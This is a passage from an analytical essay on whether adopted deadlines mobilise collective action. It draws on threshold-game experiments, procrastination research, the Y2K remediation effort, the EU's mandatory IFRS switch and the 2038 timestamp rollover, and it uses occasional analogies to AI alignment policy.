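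Groups with a known end date gave about 12 units a round, the slowest pace that would reach the 120-unit target in time. The successful ones reached it only in the last round, and the four that failed came very close. The screen did not show the running total, so counting errors may have caused some of these near misses, but a group that had aimed to finish early could have made such an error and still reached the target. When the end date was uncertain, groups gave more in the early rounds, and the successful ones reached the target by round eight on average.

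Successful groups also shared the cost less equally when the end date was uncertain. In these groups, 44 percent of players gave exactly the fair share of 20 when the end date was known, compared with 31 percent under low uncertainty and 19 percent under high uncertainty. The other players gave more or less than their share, so finishing early depended on some players paying for others.

Uncertainty about the end date did not clearly raise or lower the success rate. Eight of 12 groups succeeded with a known end date, 9 of 14 with low uncertainty and 7 of 15 with high uncertainty. The published article describes the success rate as falling with uncertainty, especially when uncertainty was high. But in a preprint of the same study, Fernández Domingos and colleagues reported a test in which differences this large would arise by chance about half the time.

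The groups with high uncertainty were also unlucky. Thirteen of their 15 games ended before round ten, whereas the stated odds imply that about nine would, so most of these groups had less time than the groups they are compared with. To be safe against the earliest possible ending, they would have needed to contribute 20 units a round, out of a maximum of 24, and they contributed less.

In successful groups with an uncertain end date, players tended to reciprocate, giving more after the others had given more and less after they had given less. This pattern did not appear when the end date was known. Reciprocity may have helped the groups with an uncertain end date, though it can also spread low giving through a group.

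This experiment is encouraging for undated problems, because people who did not know the end date started earlier. However, they knew the hazard rate and exactly how much was enough, so they could make themselves completely safe by finishing early. Their position was therefore closer to that of an organization replacing its encryption than to that of an AI developer. None of these experiments hid both the amount and the date.

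### Deadlines for individuals

An adopted deadline also has to motivate individuals within an organization, who may put off work even when nobody else could do it for them. The best-known paper on this, Ariely and Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), reports two field studies and one laboratory study. People were willing to set themselves deadlines with penalties for lateness. These deadlines improved performance, but less than some deadlines that other people imposed. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that people know they procrastinate but only partly solve the problem when left to themselves.

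The second of the three studies, which had found evenly spaced, imposed deadlines the most effective, has since failed to replicate. In *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on all three measures of performance among adults enrolled at a large public university in the United States. *Psychological Science*, which had published the original, published the replication in 2026.

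The replication casts much more doubt on whether such deadlines work than on whether people want them. *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2014), an earlier study of students, found strong demand for self-imposed deadlines. An organization may therefore sincerely ask for a deadline and still benefit little from it.

A distant deadline can work less well than no deadline. Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2022), in *Procrastination and the non-monotonic effect of deadlines on task completion*, asked people to complete an online survey in return for a charity donation. The invitations went to 3,276 people and the donation was $10, according to Harvard Business Review's *To keep people from procrastinating, don't give them a deadline* (2022). Some people had a week to respond, some a month, and some no deadline. The fewest responded when they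 had a month, and the most when they had no deadline. Many of those with a week or no deadline responded early. Knowles and colleagues suggest that people given a month felt free to put the survey off, and some then forgot it.

Campbell and colleagues' model of two partners also predicts delay when a deadline is too late, but the delay there comes from free-riding, which cannot explain the survey result because nobody else could fill in a person's survey. Forgetting is a plausible cause of delay in a short online task, but less so in a large repair program with a budget and staff. In both cases, people could take a distant deadline as permission to wait. People may also have read an invitation without a deadline as a request to answer now, which is quite different from facing a disaster at an unknown time.

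### From student games to firms and states

The numbers in these experiments do not carry over to real negotiations. Barrett and Dannenberg's dividing line, for instance, depended on the loss and the chip prices they chose. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that choosing amounts that match the real costs and uncertainties of climate policy is extremely difficult. AI alignment doesn't even have an agreed unit for measuring the required amount.

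The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over, particularly when a model predicts it from incentives that firms and states also have. A company that can save money by skipping the last piece of safety work faces the same temptation as a student with an expensive chip. Most participants were students, but uncertainty more than halved the success of the Prolific adults, who were not, when the required amount was high, so youth probably doesn't explain the effect. However, none of these people acted for an organization. A government may have better analysts than a student does, but the minister who makes a pledge may leave office before it has to be paid for.

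The games also left out most of the tools that real groups use to enforce cooperation. Players were anonymous and could not fine, sue or exclude anyone. The collapse that Barrett and Dannenberg found is therefore a prediction about groups that rely only on the fear of disaster.

In other respects, the players' problem was easier than real ones. Everyone believed in the disaster, because the experimenter had announced it, and everyone stood to lose about the same. In the repeated games, each player could also see exactly what the others had given in every round. Competing AI companies disagree about the danger and cannot easily measure one another's safety work. They can also earn money from work that brings the danger closer, while the students in these games could do nothing worse than keep their money.

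## The Year 2000 problem

Owners of computer systems, unlike the players in the laboratory games, needed persuading that the danger was real. They all knew when the year 2000 would begin, but most did little about the problem until the last four years before it.

### The fault and the clock test

A program that stores years as two digits calculates an age by subtracting the last two digits of the birth year from those of the current year. For a child born in 1995, the calculation in December 1999 is 99 − 95 = 4. A month later it is 00 − 95 = −95, and a program that drops the minus sign gives the child's age as 95. Payroll software at Berlin's German Opera produced that age in January 2000, and some parents lost a family subsidy, according to *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017). The same calculation had already gone wrong for people born before 1900. In 1992, Mary Bandar of Winona,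 in the United States, received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds when she was 104, because 92 − 88 = 4.

Programmers had several ways to repair this. The cleanest was to expand every year to four digits, but that meant changing programs, files and databases together, along with every system that exchanged dates with them. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept the two digits and added a rule for reading them, for example that 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 meant 1920 to 1999. The rule stops working when its window ends, and two connected systems with different windows will misread each other's dates. Some owners, especially outside the US, set the clock back, which postponed the problem.

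Setting the clock forward made a faulty system fail early, while its owner was watching. In mid-1997 Chrysler shut down its Sterling Heights assembly plant and turned the clocks to December 31, 1999. The security system then let nobody in or out, and the time clocks needed for payroll did not work. A Swedish nuclear utility that expected no problems set its reactor's computers to January 1, 2000, and the reactor shut down.

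Testing was simple but could be expensive, because nobody could tell in advance which few pieces of industrial equipment were faulty. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 of them used dates, and only about three of those had a fault. In *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a study for the US Commerce Department, Brown and Campbell (1999) attributed most of the cost of Y2K work to finding errors and testing the repairs. The repairs themselves were relatively inexpensive.

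### How slowly the date mobilized people

Peter de Jager, then a computer operator for IBM in Canada, noticed in 1978 that operators were typing only two digits for the year into a system called Canadian Online Tellers. In an oral history by Columbia Engineering, de Jager recalls warning a boss, who replied that somebody would fix it in the 22 years that remained. In 1993 de Jager published "Doomsday 2000" in the trade magazine *Computerworld*, and at first people laughed at it.

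A British survey of 535 public and private organizations in May 1995 found that 70 percent of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with only 15 percent of senior managers, who controlled the funding for repairs. Only 8 percent of the organizations had carried out a full audit of their systems.

US spending also started slowly. The research firm IDC estimated it at $4.6 billion in 1995, $15.5 billion in 1996, $27.3 billion in 1997, $31.9 billion in 1998 and $28.9 billion in 1999, with about $6 billion still to come. Less than a fifth of the total was spent by the end of 1996. The approaching date must explain some of this rise, but over the same years several outsiders gained ways to make senior managers pay attention.

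When auditors approve a company's accounts, they normally accept that the company will stay in business. That was in doubt for a company whose billing might stop in January 2000. Thomas, who led Y2K consulting internationally for Deloitte, recalls that by 1997 most audit firms had written to their clients asking for proof that all critical systems would work. The letters prompted many requests to suppliers. The formal duty in the US was narrower. The SEC (1998), the US securities regulator, explained that guidance from the accountants' professional body told auditors to consider whether Y2K would affect a client's financial statements and its ability to continue in business, but did not require them to judge its effect on operations.

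The SEC itself relied on disclosure. Its staff told public companies they had to report any material effect of Y2K on their business, including the cost of repairs and the risk of failures at other firms. The share of annual reports containing the phrase "Year 2000" rose from 11 percent in early 1997 to 70 percent a year later. Much of the new text was of little use to investors, though, because 64 percent of the companies the staff surveyed gave no timetable for their repairs and 78 percent gave no cost estimate. Disclosure rules quickly got companies to mention the problem, but that is a much smaller achievement than getting them to fix it. The SEC later took action against brokers that failed to report on their readiness.

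Business partners could apply pressure more directly. About a tenth of the machines that read Visa cards could not handle a card that expired after 1999. Visa, then a consortium of some 20,000 banks, set its own deadline for fixing them, but a year after it had passed, about 1.3 million outlets still had faulty machines. Because the deadline alone had proved too weak, Visa announced in January 1997 that it would impose monthly fines on banks that had problems processing its cards. Large multinational companies put similar pressure on their suppliers and their own foreign sites, and some industries began publishing assessments of the industries they depended on. Telephone companies, for example, assessed power companies, which in turn assessed telephone companies and banks.

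Competition also seems to have helped. The study *y2k spending by entrepreneurial firms* found that firms in more competitive industries spent more on Y2K. Brown and Campbell had expected such firms to weigh costs closely and accept some risk of failure because they could not pass the cost on to customers, but fear of losing those customers may have mattered more.

National and international leadership arrived last. President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion on February 4, 1998, less than 23 months before January 1, 2000, with John Koskinen in charge. The council set up more than 20 working groups, each pairing a federal agency with the trade associations of one sector. About 120 countries sent delegates to the first UN meeting on the problem in December 1998, and Koskinen thought perhaps half the delegates weren't sure why they were there. The UN-backed International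 Y2K Cooperation Center opened the following February with money from the World Bank. By the second meeting, in June 1999, nearly all of the more than 170 countries attending had started a serious national effort.

### Inventories, grades and legal protection

Before repairing anything, an organization had to find out what it owned. The US Defense Department did not know how many critical systems it had. One oil company found more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Thomas once addressed the 60 IT directors of a large British group and found that none was confident they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. This was often because departed programmers had kept the latest versions in their own directories.

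The most visible pressure on US agencies came from Representative Stephen Horn, a House subcommittee chairman who gave them letter grades. Route Fifty's *4 agencies earn A's on 2000 report card* (1996) reported that in the first round, in August 1996, four agencies got As, ten got Ds and four got Fs, including two that had not answered the survey. The reports later became quarterly. According to Government Executive (1998), Horn lowered the government's overall grade from D− to F in June 1998 because repairs had slowed with less than a year left before the March 1999 target.

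| When | Horn's overall grade | Critical federal systems ready |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1998 | F | 40% |
| September 1998 | D | 50% |
| Early 1999 | C+ | 79% |
| End of 1999 | B+ | 99.9% |

The percentages come from agencies' reports to the White House budget office, OMB, and make the process look tidier than it was. The September 1998 figure covered 7,343 critical systems, according to Nextgov's *Feds get a D for Y2K progress* (1998), but the final one covered only 6,175, so agencies had retired or reclassified more than a thousand. Horn acknowledged that his grades relied on the same self-reporting. Umpleby, who gathered consultants' experiences of Y2K projects, describes how a middle manager with ten faulty systems might sign a contract to repair six of them and then report six as done. Consultants heard gloomier assessments the further down an organization they asked.

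The final overall grade still obscured poor grades for some agencies. *Horn issues final Y2K report cards, chastises agencies that still aren't ready* (Dat, 1999) reported that the Justice Department got a D and the Treasury a C, and that the Federal Aviation Administration drew severe criticism. By then OMB had stopped ranking agencies and was demanding monthly reports on each unfinished system. It had also picked 43 programs that directly affected people's health, safety or welfare and asked agencies to test them from end to end, including the parts that states and private firms ran.

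Owners also needed information from suppliers, who had reason to withhold it. A supplier could be sued if it declared a product ready and the product failed, and it might lose customers if it admitted a fault. OMB's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1998) reported in August 1998 that some vendors were reluctant to tell even the federal government about their products. In October 1998 Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which limited companies' liability for good-faith statements about Y2K and eased antitrust worries about sharing information within an industry. A second law, in July 1999, discouraged frivolous lawsuits and encouraged the parties to repair faults before going to court.

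The protection helped but was incomplete. In a 1999 survey that Brown and Campbell cite, 22 percent of firms thought they were in better shape than their lawyers would let them say. Some suppliers abused the demand for assurances by refusing to certify equipment they knew contained no clock, so that customers would buy a new model.

Organizations wrote contingency plans in case the repairs missed something. Federal agencies submitted theirs in June 1999, listing their critical functions, the manual methods that could keep those functions running, and the triggers for switching to those methods. By October they also had plans for the days around the rollover. Many companies and utilities kept extra staff on hand the night of the rollover or ran equipment manually. For late starters abroad, a contingency plan was sometimes the only preparation still possible.

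### Costs and results

The usual figure for US spending is $100 billion, a rough estimate from November 1999. About $8.5 billion of that was federal. Brown and Campbell were confident only that the total would be at least $50 billion and thought it unlikely to exceed $150 billion. Firms often could not separate Y2K work from ordinary maintenance, and some replaced systems that they would have replaced a little later anyway. OMB's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999) explains that the federal figure excludes upgrades agencies would have made anyway and the federal share of repairs to state systems. Estimates of worldwide spending range from about $300 billion to $500 billion, but Thomas considers them poorly supported.

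Very little happened that night. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem counted hundreds of reported failures and judged none seriously disruptive (*Y2K Aftermath*, 2000). A fault at a bank delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day. Some shops charged customers twice because they had not installed a free software update. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. The true number of failures is unknown because system owners had no reason to publicize them. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents on the Cooperation Center's website, although reliable news services had reported some there.

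At least one failure caused harm after the Senate committee had finished its work. From January 2000, a computer system used by nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. Some high-risk women were told they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome.

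Repairs made in a hurry caused trouble too. A faulty Y2K fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. An immovable date ensures that people stop working on time, but they may not have finished testing. Many companies decided to replace old systems, added new features, ran late and then cut testing short to meet the date. An Australian utility whose replacement system was badly installed could no longer bill customers accurately, ran out of money and needed a rescue by the state government.

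### Was the money wasted?

The economist John Quiggin was one of the few Australian commentators to doubt the danger in print before 2000. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) argued that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. Repairs prevented some fairly minor problems, and a few critical systems deserved thorough work. For the rest, he recommended fix on failure, which means repairing a system only after it breaks, as people do with most software errors.

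Italy is Quiggin's main example. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its repairs covered only critical systems. A British business group advised travelers to avoid the country for five weeks around New Year. Eastern Europe did even less, but neither it nor Italy suffered noticeably. In the US, officials had worried about 23 million small businesses, many of them unprepared, but few of these reported failures either. Some officials explained the good results abroad by saying that other countries depended less on computers. Quiggin found that plausible for very poor countries but absurd for Italy.

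Quiggin also thought that people could have known in time. The consultancy Gartner expected 35 percent of Y2K failures to occur during 1999, when many organizations began their 2000 financial year, and 65 percent in 2000. That implies about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system during 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was twice zero. Thomas drew much the same comfort at the time, telling Columbia Engineering that the absence of a growing flood of failures had made a good outcome look likely. (Thomas still filled the baths at home with water.)

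This argument is stronger than its critics usually admit, but it applies to less of the spending than Quiggin suggests. The reassuring evidence came from systems that owners had already spent years repairing, so it could show only that further repairs were unnecessary. By IDC's figures, American organizations had spent about 70 percent of their total by the end of 1998. If they had all switched to fix on failure on January 1, 1999, they could have saved at most the other 30 percent, or about $35 billion.

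Italy is also a weaker example of neglect than it seems. It spent about $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999 alone. The Cooperation Center had no count of computers, so it divided each country's spending that year by its number of telephone lines, which gave $97 for Italy and $195 for the US. Italy was therefore still spending substantially, at half the American rate, when repairs had become much cheaper. However, the US had also spent heavily in earlier years, so the gap in total spending was probably wider. Bulgaria, at $2 a line, would have been a better example for Quiggin, though it may have had far fewer computers per telephone line.

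The Senate committee thought observers had underestimated how much repair work took place in the last two months of 1999. Late starters could use finished tools and other people's test results, and they received corrected software from the same international suppliers. Early on, nobody had known where in a power station or telephone exchange a faulty chip might be. By 1999 the Cooperation Center could tell late starters that serious risks were confined to a few situations.

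Quiggin had two answers to this. If safety required checking huge numbers of individual devices, copying could not have replaced that work, and if copying did work, Australia should have waited and copied too. The first answer has some force, but the second doesn't account for the early starters, who paid for the searching that let others save money by waiting. If every country had waited, there would have been nothing to copy. The Cooperation Center added that the countries that started early depended most on computers and felt least able to wait. Italy's outcome therefore shows that Italy benefited from free-riding, but not that the early work was worthless.

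Thomas's other evidence is the failures that owners caught in testing. British engineers found that the Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired. BP's consultants found an error on its oil platforms that, in the company's view, justified the whole program. But finding a fault early is worth the expense only if finding it late would have been worse. An air-defense missile can't wait for a technician the way an office computer with the wrong date can. Fix on failure also assumes that somebody notices the failure, but the hospital system kept running and printed plausible results.

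At least one date error has shut down industrial equipment, although Quiggin doubted that this could happen, partly because earlier leap years had caused no publicized trouble. A control program at an aluminum plant subtracted the number of days already counted from 366. On December 31, 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, the result was zero, which the program could not handle. The shutdown damaged equipment. The operators warned a sister plant in Tasmania, which switched to manual control in time.

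The sceptics were closer to the truth about embedded chips in general, though. Most of the frightening predictions involved the chips in lifts, pumps and power stations. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 percent of them would fail. Analysis of tests from the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001 percent, or 10 chips in a million instead of 20,000 to 30,000. Both figures are predictions, and nobody measured the actual rate. The lower one also came too late to save much money. According to the Cooperation Center, people had too rarely asked what a "failure" would do. Often a machine would have recorded the wrong date and kept working.

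### Blame

Quiggin attributes the overspending to people expecting blame for repairing too little but not for repairing too much. A manager who recommended fix on failure would get modest credit for saving money but could lose a career if something broke. Recommending that everything be repaired carried no such risk, because if nothing broke in January, the repairs would appear to have worked. The threat of lawsuits strengthened this incentive. Jurors could easily understand the fault, a complete repair was possible, and everyone had known the date, so a company that had chosen to wait would have had a poor defense. Lawsuits over unnecessary repairs were unlikely, and Quiggin notes that there were none.

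Umpleby describes the manager of a large British Y2K project who privately believed that the effects would be small but did not tell senior managers, because the project needed their commitment. Rob England, who promoted Y2K work for a software vendor in Asia and the Pacific, defended the practice to Columbia Engineering, saying that organizations "needed panicking" because hardly anybody had acted until the last couple of years before 2000.

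Quiggin expected the fear of lawsuits to push spending highest in English-speaking countries, where such suits are common. The Cooperation Center's figures do not fully match this prediction. Sweden, which has a different legal tradition, spent the most per telephone line of the 50 countries, at $318. Fear of blame from customers, regulators or voters could still have raised spending there, and the index covers only one year.

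Brown and Campbell described the same pressure with more approval. A firm left to itself would ignore the damage its failure did to others. Public attention meant that a failure would also bring bad publicity, so large firms, banks and utilities spent more than they otherwise would have, which protected the rest of the economy. The attention also tempted firms to sound more confident than they were. Blame can therefore make up for some free-riding, but it is a poor way to find out how large a problem is, because it punishes doubters and rewards reassuring announcements. It also works only when outsiders can recognize the fault and the owner could have repaired it, and AI alignment does not yet meet either condition.

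Quiggin proposed modest remedies. Governments could appoint an official sceptic, as the Catholic Church once did with the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood. They could also evaluate prevention programs afterwards. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion on Y2K, but its official account was a 17-page report that did not analyse costs and benefits.

### A case without a control group

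Investors' reactions are one possible substitute for that missing evaluation. Garcia-Feijoo and Wingender (2007), in *Y2K*, measured how far share prices moved beyond their expected changes when companies made announcements about the problem. Firms that won contracts for Y2K work gained 0.76 percent on the day, while firms that declared themselves ready lost 0.36 percent. Among the firms that declared themselves ready, those that had spent more did better than those that had spent less. The average effect across all announcements did not differ significantly from zero. A separate study, also titled *Y2K* (2008), found no positive reaction when banks announced that they had solved the problem.

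This could mean that investors thought the repairs were worthless, or that they already expected the company to be ready and so learned nothing good from the announcement. Garcia-Feijoo and Wingender concluded that investors could distinguish companies for which Y2K mattered from those for which it did not. They also found that companies that had declared themselves ready outperformed others in their industries after 2000, in both operating results and share returns. Better repairs or better management could explain this. Share prices reflect what investors believed, and investors also had no unrepaired economy for comparison.

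Comparing countries does not solve the problem. Those most dependent on computers spent the most, which makes spending look less effective than it was. Software updates also carried repairs to countries that did little themselves, so those countries do not show what would have happened without repairs. Both distortions bias the comparison toward Quiggin's conclusion. Reporting was patchy everywhere, so small differences in outcomes are impossible to detect.

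The clock tests are the best evidence because each one showed what an unrepaired system would do. If owners had tested a random sample of unrepaired systems and recorded how long each failure took to notice and repair, they could have estimated the cost of fixing systems only after they failed. Instead, they mostly recorded memorable failures, like Chrysler's locked gates, and a few complete counts, like Kraft's three faulty controllers out of 832.

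Every owner faced the same date, so no comparison can isolate its effect. The date was not enough by itself, since de Jager's boss knew it in 1978 and did nothing. When spending rose, the date was close, auditors were writing letters, and tests were producing failures that managers could see. These pressures also depended on one another, since auditors could ask whether a company would survive January 2000 only because the date was fixed and known to everyone.

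## The switch to international accounting standards and the year 2038 problem

Two other cases help separate the effect of a date from the other pressures around Y2K. European companies had to switch to common accounting standards by a set date, but nothing would have broken on that date. The 2038 rollover has a failure date as fixed as Y2K's, but it is distant.

### What companies had to change

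Before 2005, EU countries generally set their own accounting rules, which made it hard for investors to compare companies across borders. International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), written by an independent board in London, offered a common set of rules.

A change in accounting rules can alter a company's profit even if its business stays the same. Suppose a shop buys a lamp for $10 and later an identical one for $12, then sells one of them for $15. American rules let the shop count the newer lamp as the one it sold, for a profit of $3. International standards (IFRS) forbid this method. If the shop counts the older lamp as sold, it reports a profit of $5 and may owe more tax. In a study of 175 companies, reported in The Accountant, profits were higher under IFRS than under the old national rules by 51 percent in Britain, 18 percent in Italy and 12 percent in Ireland. The companies'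 net equity (what they own minus what they owe) fell, which matters to a company whose loan agreement requires a minimum net worth.

The SEC's *Roadmap for the Potential Use of Financial Statements* (2008) considers the same switch for American companies and describes the work it would require. Companies would have to change the systems that collect financial information and the controls that check it. They would need IFRS figures from businesses they partly owned, which might not use IFRS themselves. Accountants, auditors, audit committees, actuaries and valuation experts would all need training. Investors would too, because they would have to understand the new accounts to benefit from being able to compare them.

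### A deadline made by law

The European Union passed its regulation on international accounting standards in July 2002, about two and a half years before the first financial years it covered, to give companies and governments time to adapt. The regulation applied directly in every member state, so no national parliament could delay it by failing to pass its own version.

Before the switch, companies were free to prepare accounts under the international standards, but only 200 to 300 EU companies did, according to the European Commission. By the time of the Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) N° 1606/2002* (2015), listed companies across the Union were reporting under the same rules. Companies bore most of the cost, while investors and the wider economy shared the benefits, so many companies would probably have kept leaving the switch to others if they had had the choice.

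The accounting switch is good evidence that an adopted deadline can move a large group when nothing would fail on that date. But it doesn't show the effect of the date apart from the law, because the legal duty to switch needed a starting date to take effect, and companies could have ignored the date if no law had required them to meet it. Listed companies were also unusually easy to regulate, because the authorities already knew who all of them were.

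### Where the benefits came from

The purpose of the law was to make accounts more transparent and comparable, so that financial markets would work better. Researchers often test this by measuring liquidity, or how cheaply investors can trade a company's shares. One measure is the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell a share. Traders widen the gap when they fear the other side knows more about the company, so better accounts should narrow it.

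In *Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World*, Daske, Hail and colleagues (2008) studied more than 3,100 companies in 26 countries that had to adopt the standards. These companies' bid-ask spreads narrowed by about 6 percent of the earlier median, relative to companies elsewhere. Their cost of capital, the return that investors demand, fell by about a quarter of a percentage point, but only when measured a year before the switch. Investors may have priced in the new accounts early, which would mean they believed the date would hold.

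The gains occurred only in countries that enforced their laws strictly and where companies had good reasons to be open with investors. Companies that had already adopted the standards voluntarily also gained when the standards became compulsory, and gained more than the companies forced to switch, although their own rules had hardly changed. Daske and colleagues tested whether these companies benefited from having more competitors with comparable accounts, but found no statistical support for this.

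They also ran a stricter test. Companies end their financial years in different months, so the first IFRS accounts in each country appeared gradually. If the new accounts caused the gains, liquidity should have improved most in the months when many companies first published them. Liquidity did improve as more companies reported, but by considerably less than in the yearly comparison. Something else in those years probably caused part of the gain.

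Many other rule changes could explain the effects attributed to IFRS. In a talk to doctoral students, Leuz (2015) showed a timeline of new EU rules on market abuse, company disclosure, share prospectuses, takeovers and investment services, all from about the same period. Adding more studies does not help if they all attribute the effects of these changes to IFRS.

Many governments also tightened enforcement of financial reporting when they introduced the standards, partly because the EU required them to ensure compliance. To separate the effects of the two changes, Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, asked regulators, accountants and academics when 56 countries had made substantial changes to enforcement, such as creating a new supervisory agency or reviewing accounts proactively. They measured liquidity for each quarter from 2001 to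 2009.

| Group | Accounting standards | Enforcement | Liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK | Switched | Changed at the same time | Rose by 18 to 23% |
| Other countries with strong regulators | Switched | No change at the time | Little or no gain |
| Voluntary adopters in the five countries above | Had already switched | Changed | Rose |
| Voluntary adopters in other EU countries | Had already switched | No change at the time | No gain |
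| Sweden, Hong Kong and Turkey | Had already switched | Changed later | Rose around the enforcement change |
| Japan | Did not switch | Changed in 2005 | Rose around the enforcement change |

Liquidity rose where enforcement changed, whether or not the standards changed too. The other EU rules do not explain the pattern, because the gains remained when Christensen and colleagues compared companies that had reported under IFRS with companies in the same country and quarter that had not yet done so. They concluded that the standards were unlikely to be an important cause of the gains.

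That conclusion may go too far. Barth and Israeli (2013), in *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, thought the same evidence, taken at face value, suggested that both the standards and enforcement mattered. Japan is the only country in the comparison that changed enforcement without first adopting the standards, and its reforms may have differed from those in Europe. Governments that strengthened enforcement may also have changed other things, such as the regulation of auditors. And liquidity is only one possible benefit. The European Commission judged that the benefits of the switch outweighed its costs, though it could not isolate the effect of IFRS either and relied partly on 200 voluntary responses to a consultation.

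All these studies measure the effects of the switch, but none tests whether the deadline caused them. The deadline produced accounts prepared under new rules, which the law could easily specify. Most of the measured gain in liquidity appeared where regulators also did more to check the accounts. A deadline for AI developers to publish safety plans could similarly get every plan published on time but change little unless someone competent examined them.

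### The American switch that never came

In November 2008, the SEC proposed seven milestones and a decision in 2011 on whether to make IFRS compulsory, rather than a fixed date for everyone to prepare for. If the agency required IFRS, the largest companies would start with financial years ending on or after December 15, 2014, and smaller ones would follow over the next two years.

Even if all seven milestones had been reached, the SEC would still have had to find that the switch served investors and the public interest before requiring it. Some milestones were also outside the control of the SEC and American companies. One was secure, independent funding for the foundation that oversees the London board, and that funding depended on contributions from around the world.

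Another milestone was education and training. The SEC would consider how ready investors, companies and auditors were before requiring IFRS, but most of them had little reason to retrain until IFRS was required. Even so, several large accounting firms had already begun offering free online courses. A company that began converting its systems, however, risked spending money to prepare for a rule that might never be adopted.

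Waiting for the decision was also risky. The SEC expected to require three years of accounts in the first IFRS report, so a company due to switch in 2014 would need IFRS figures from January 2012, immediately after the decision. It would also have to keep reporting under the American rules until late 2014. The Journal of Accountancy reported that companies objected to the cost and said a decision in 2011 would leave them too little time.

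The people who had proposed the plan soon left office. *What the SEC's roadmap means for the future of IFRS* pointed out that the 90-day comment period pushed any adoption into the term of the next SEC chair. In February 2010 the commission ordered its staff to study the question further, and the SEC (2012) published their final report in July 2012. Law firm Cahill's summary, *SEC Staff Publishes Final Report on Work Plan* (2012), noted that the report made no recommendation on whether, how or when to adopt IFRS. Three years later American companies still could not choose to use IFRS for their domestic reports.

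The funding milestone was still unresolved seventeen years after the roadmap. In September 2025, according to Thomson Reuters, SEC chair Paul Atkins warned that if the London board did not receive full and stable funding, the agency might reconsider its 2007 decision to let foreign companies file IFRS accounts without reconciling them to American rules. Reversing that decision would mean the US accepted less IFRS reporting than it did when the roadmap was issued.

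Europe's switch succeeded with a firm date and America's failed with a conditional one, but Europe also needed the switch more. It had many national rulebooks, and some of its companies had to prepare a second set of accounts to raise money abroad. The US already had a single rulebook, which was more detailed than IFRS and had been in use for longer. European politicians could set a firm date partly because they had already agreed that they wanted a common standard, whereas American regulators had not. The US case shows only that a target date does little to settle a disagreement about whether to do the work at all.

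### Why the count of seconds runs out

The 2038 date will arrive regardless of what anyone decides. Many computers keep time by counting the seconds since the start of January 1, 1970, in Coordinated Universal Time. Older systems store this count in 32 bits, or binary digits. One bit indicates the sign, and the other 31 can represent numbers up to 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647.

A signed 32-bit count of seconds starting on January 1, 1970, reaches its maximum at 03:14:07 on January 19, 2038. One second later, its binary value changes from a 0 followed by 31 ones to a 1 followed by 31 zeros, which represents −2,147,483,648. Kaspersky's *Epochalypse Now* explains that the clock then jumps back to December 13, 1901, although some systems may return to 1970 instead. A 64-bit count would last for hundreds of billions of years.

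Switching to 64-bit times is difficult because programs rely on libraries, which are collections of code that many programs share. A program and a library that exchange a time must use the same number of bytes for it. If the program sets aside four bytes and the library writes eight, the extra four can overwrite adjacent data. Developers therefore have to convert the libraries and all the programs that depend on them together.

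### Who has repaired it so far

Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system maintained largely by volunteers, switched to 64-bit time in Debian 13, released in 2025. The change affected more than 1,200 libraries. Debian now uses 64-bit time on every type of processor it supports except i386, the old 32-bit design for personal computers.

Most of the difficulty was on 32-bit ARM processors, which are common in small devices. Many libraries for these processors switched to the new format but kept the internal name that programs use to find a compatible version. An old program from outside Debian may therefore load a new library without any warning. Debian warns owners to rebuild such programs and check them for data loss, since they might otherwise keep running with corrupted data.

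Debian did not switch i386 to the new time format because i386 is now used mainly to run old software, which the change could break. According to Debian's *Issues to be aware of for trixie* (Debian 13), the project no longer provides an installer or an official kernel, the core of the operating system, for i386 machines. People can still run i386 programs on newer processors, but those programs use the old time format.

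FreeBSD, another free operating system, finished earlier. In the forum thread *Do we have a plan for 2038?*, a user pointed out that all its processor types except i386 had moved to 64-bit time by June 2017, and complained that people kept raising a problem nearly all major operating systems had already solved. Another user replied that backup software and embedded devices could still be major problems.

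This is a good deal of progress for a problem due in 2038. In late 1988, when 2000 was as far off as 2038 is now, Peter de Jager was still more than four years from publishing the warning that people laughed at. But not all of the progress happened because of the deadline. Many owners got a 64-bit clock when they replaced a 32-bit computer with a 64-bit one, usually because they wanted more memory or speed. The maintainers who converted the remaining 32-bit systems did act because of 2038, and everyone who installs the new version gets their repairs.

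The work that reaches individual owners has much less support. Two security researchers, Trey Darley and Pedro Umbelino, founded the Epochalypse Project, which depends on volunteers. It lists the work that remains even where a fix exists: finding affected systems, testing them, getting manufacturers to cooperate, scheduling the changes and finding enough skilled people. American organizations spent billions of dollars a year on similar work for Y2K. Some manufacturers and governments may be doing more about 2038 than this suggests, but the operating-system repairs and a volunteer campaign do not show that the date has already mobilized a massive effort.

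The same money may also fix fewer systems than it did for Y2K. SecurityWeek points out that owners often fixed Y2K with software changes alone, while moving to a 64-bit clock may require fundamental changes to older equipment. A payment terminal, router or industrial controller may need replacing.

### What eleven years of warning does

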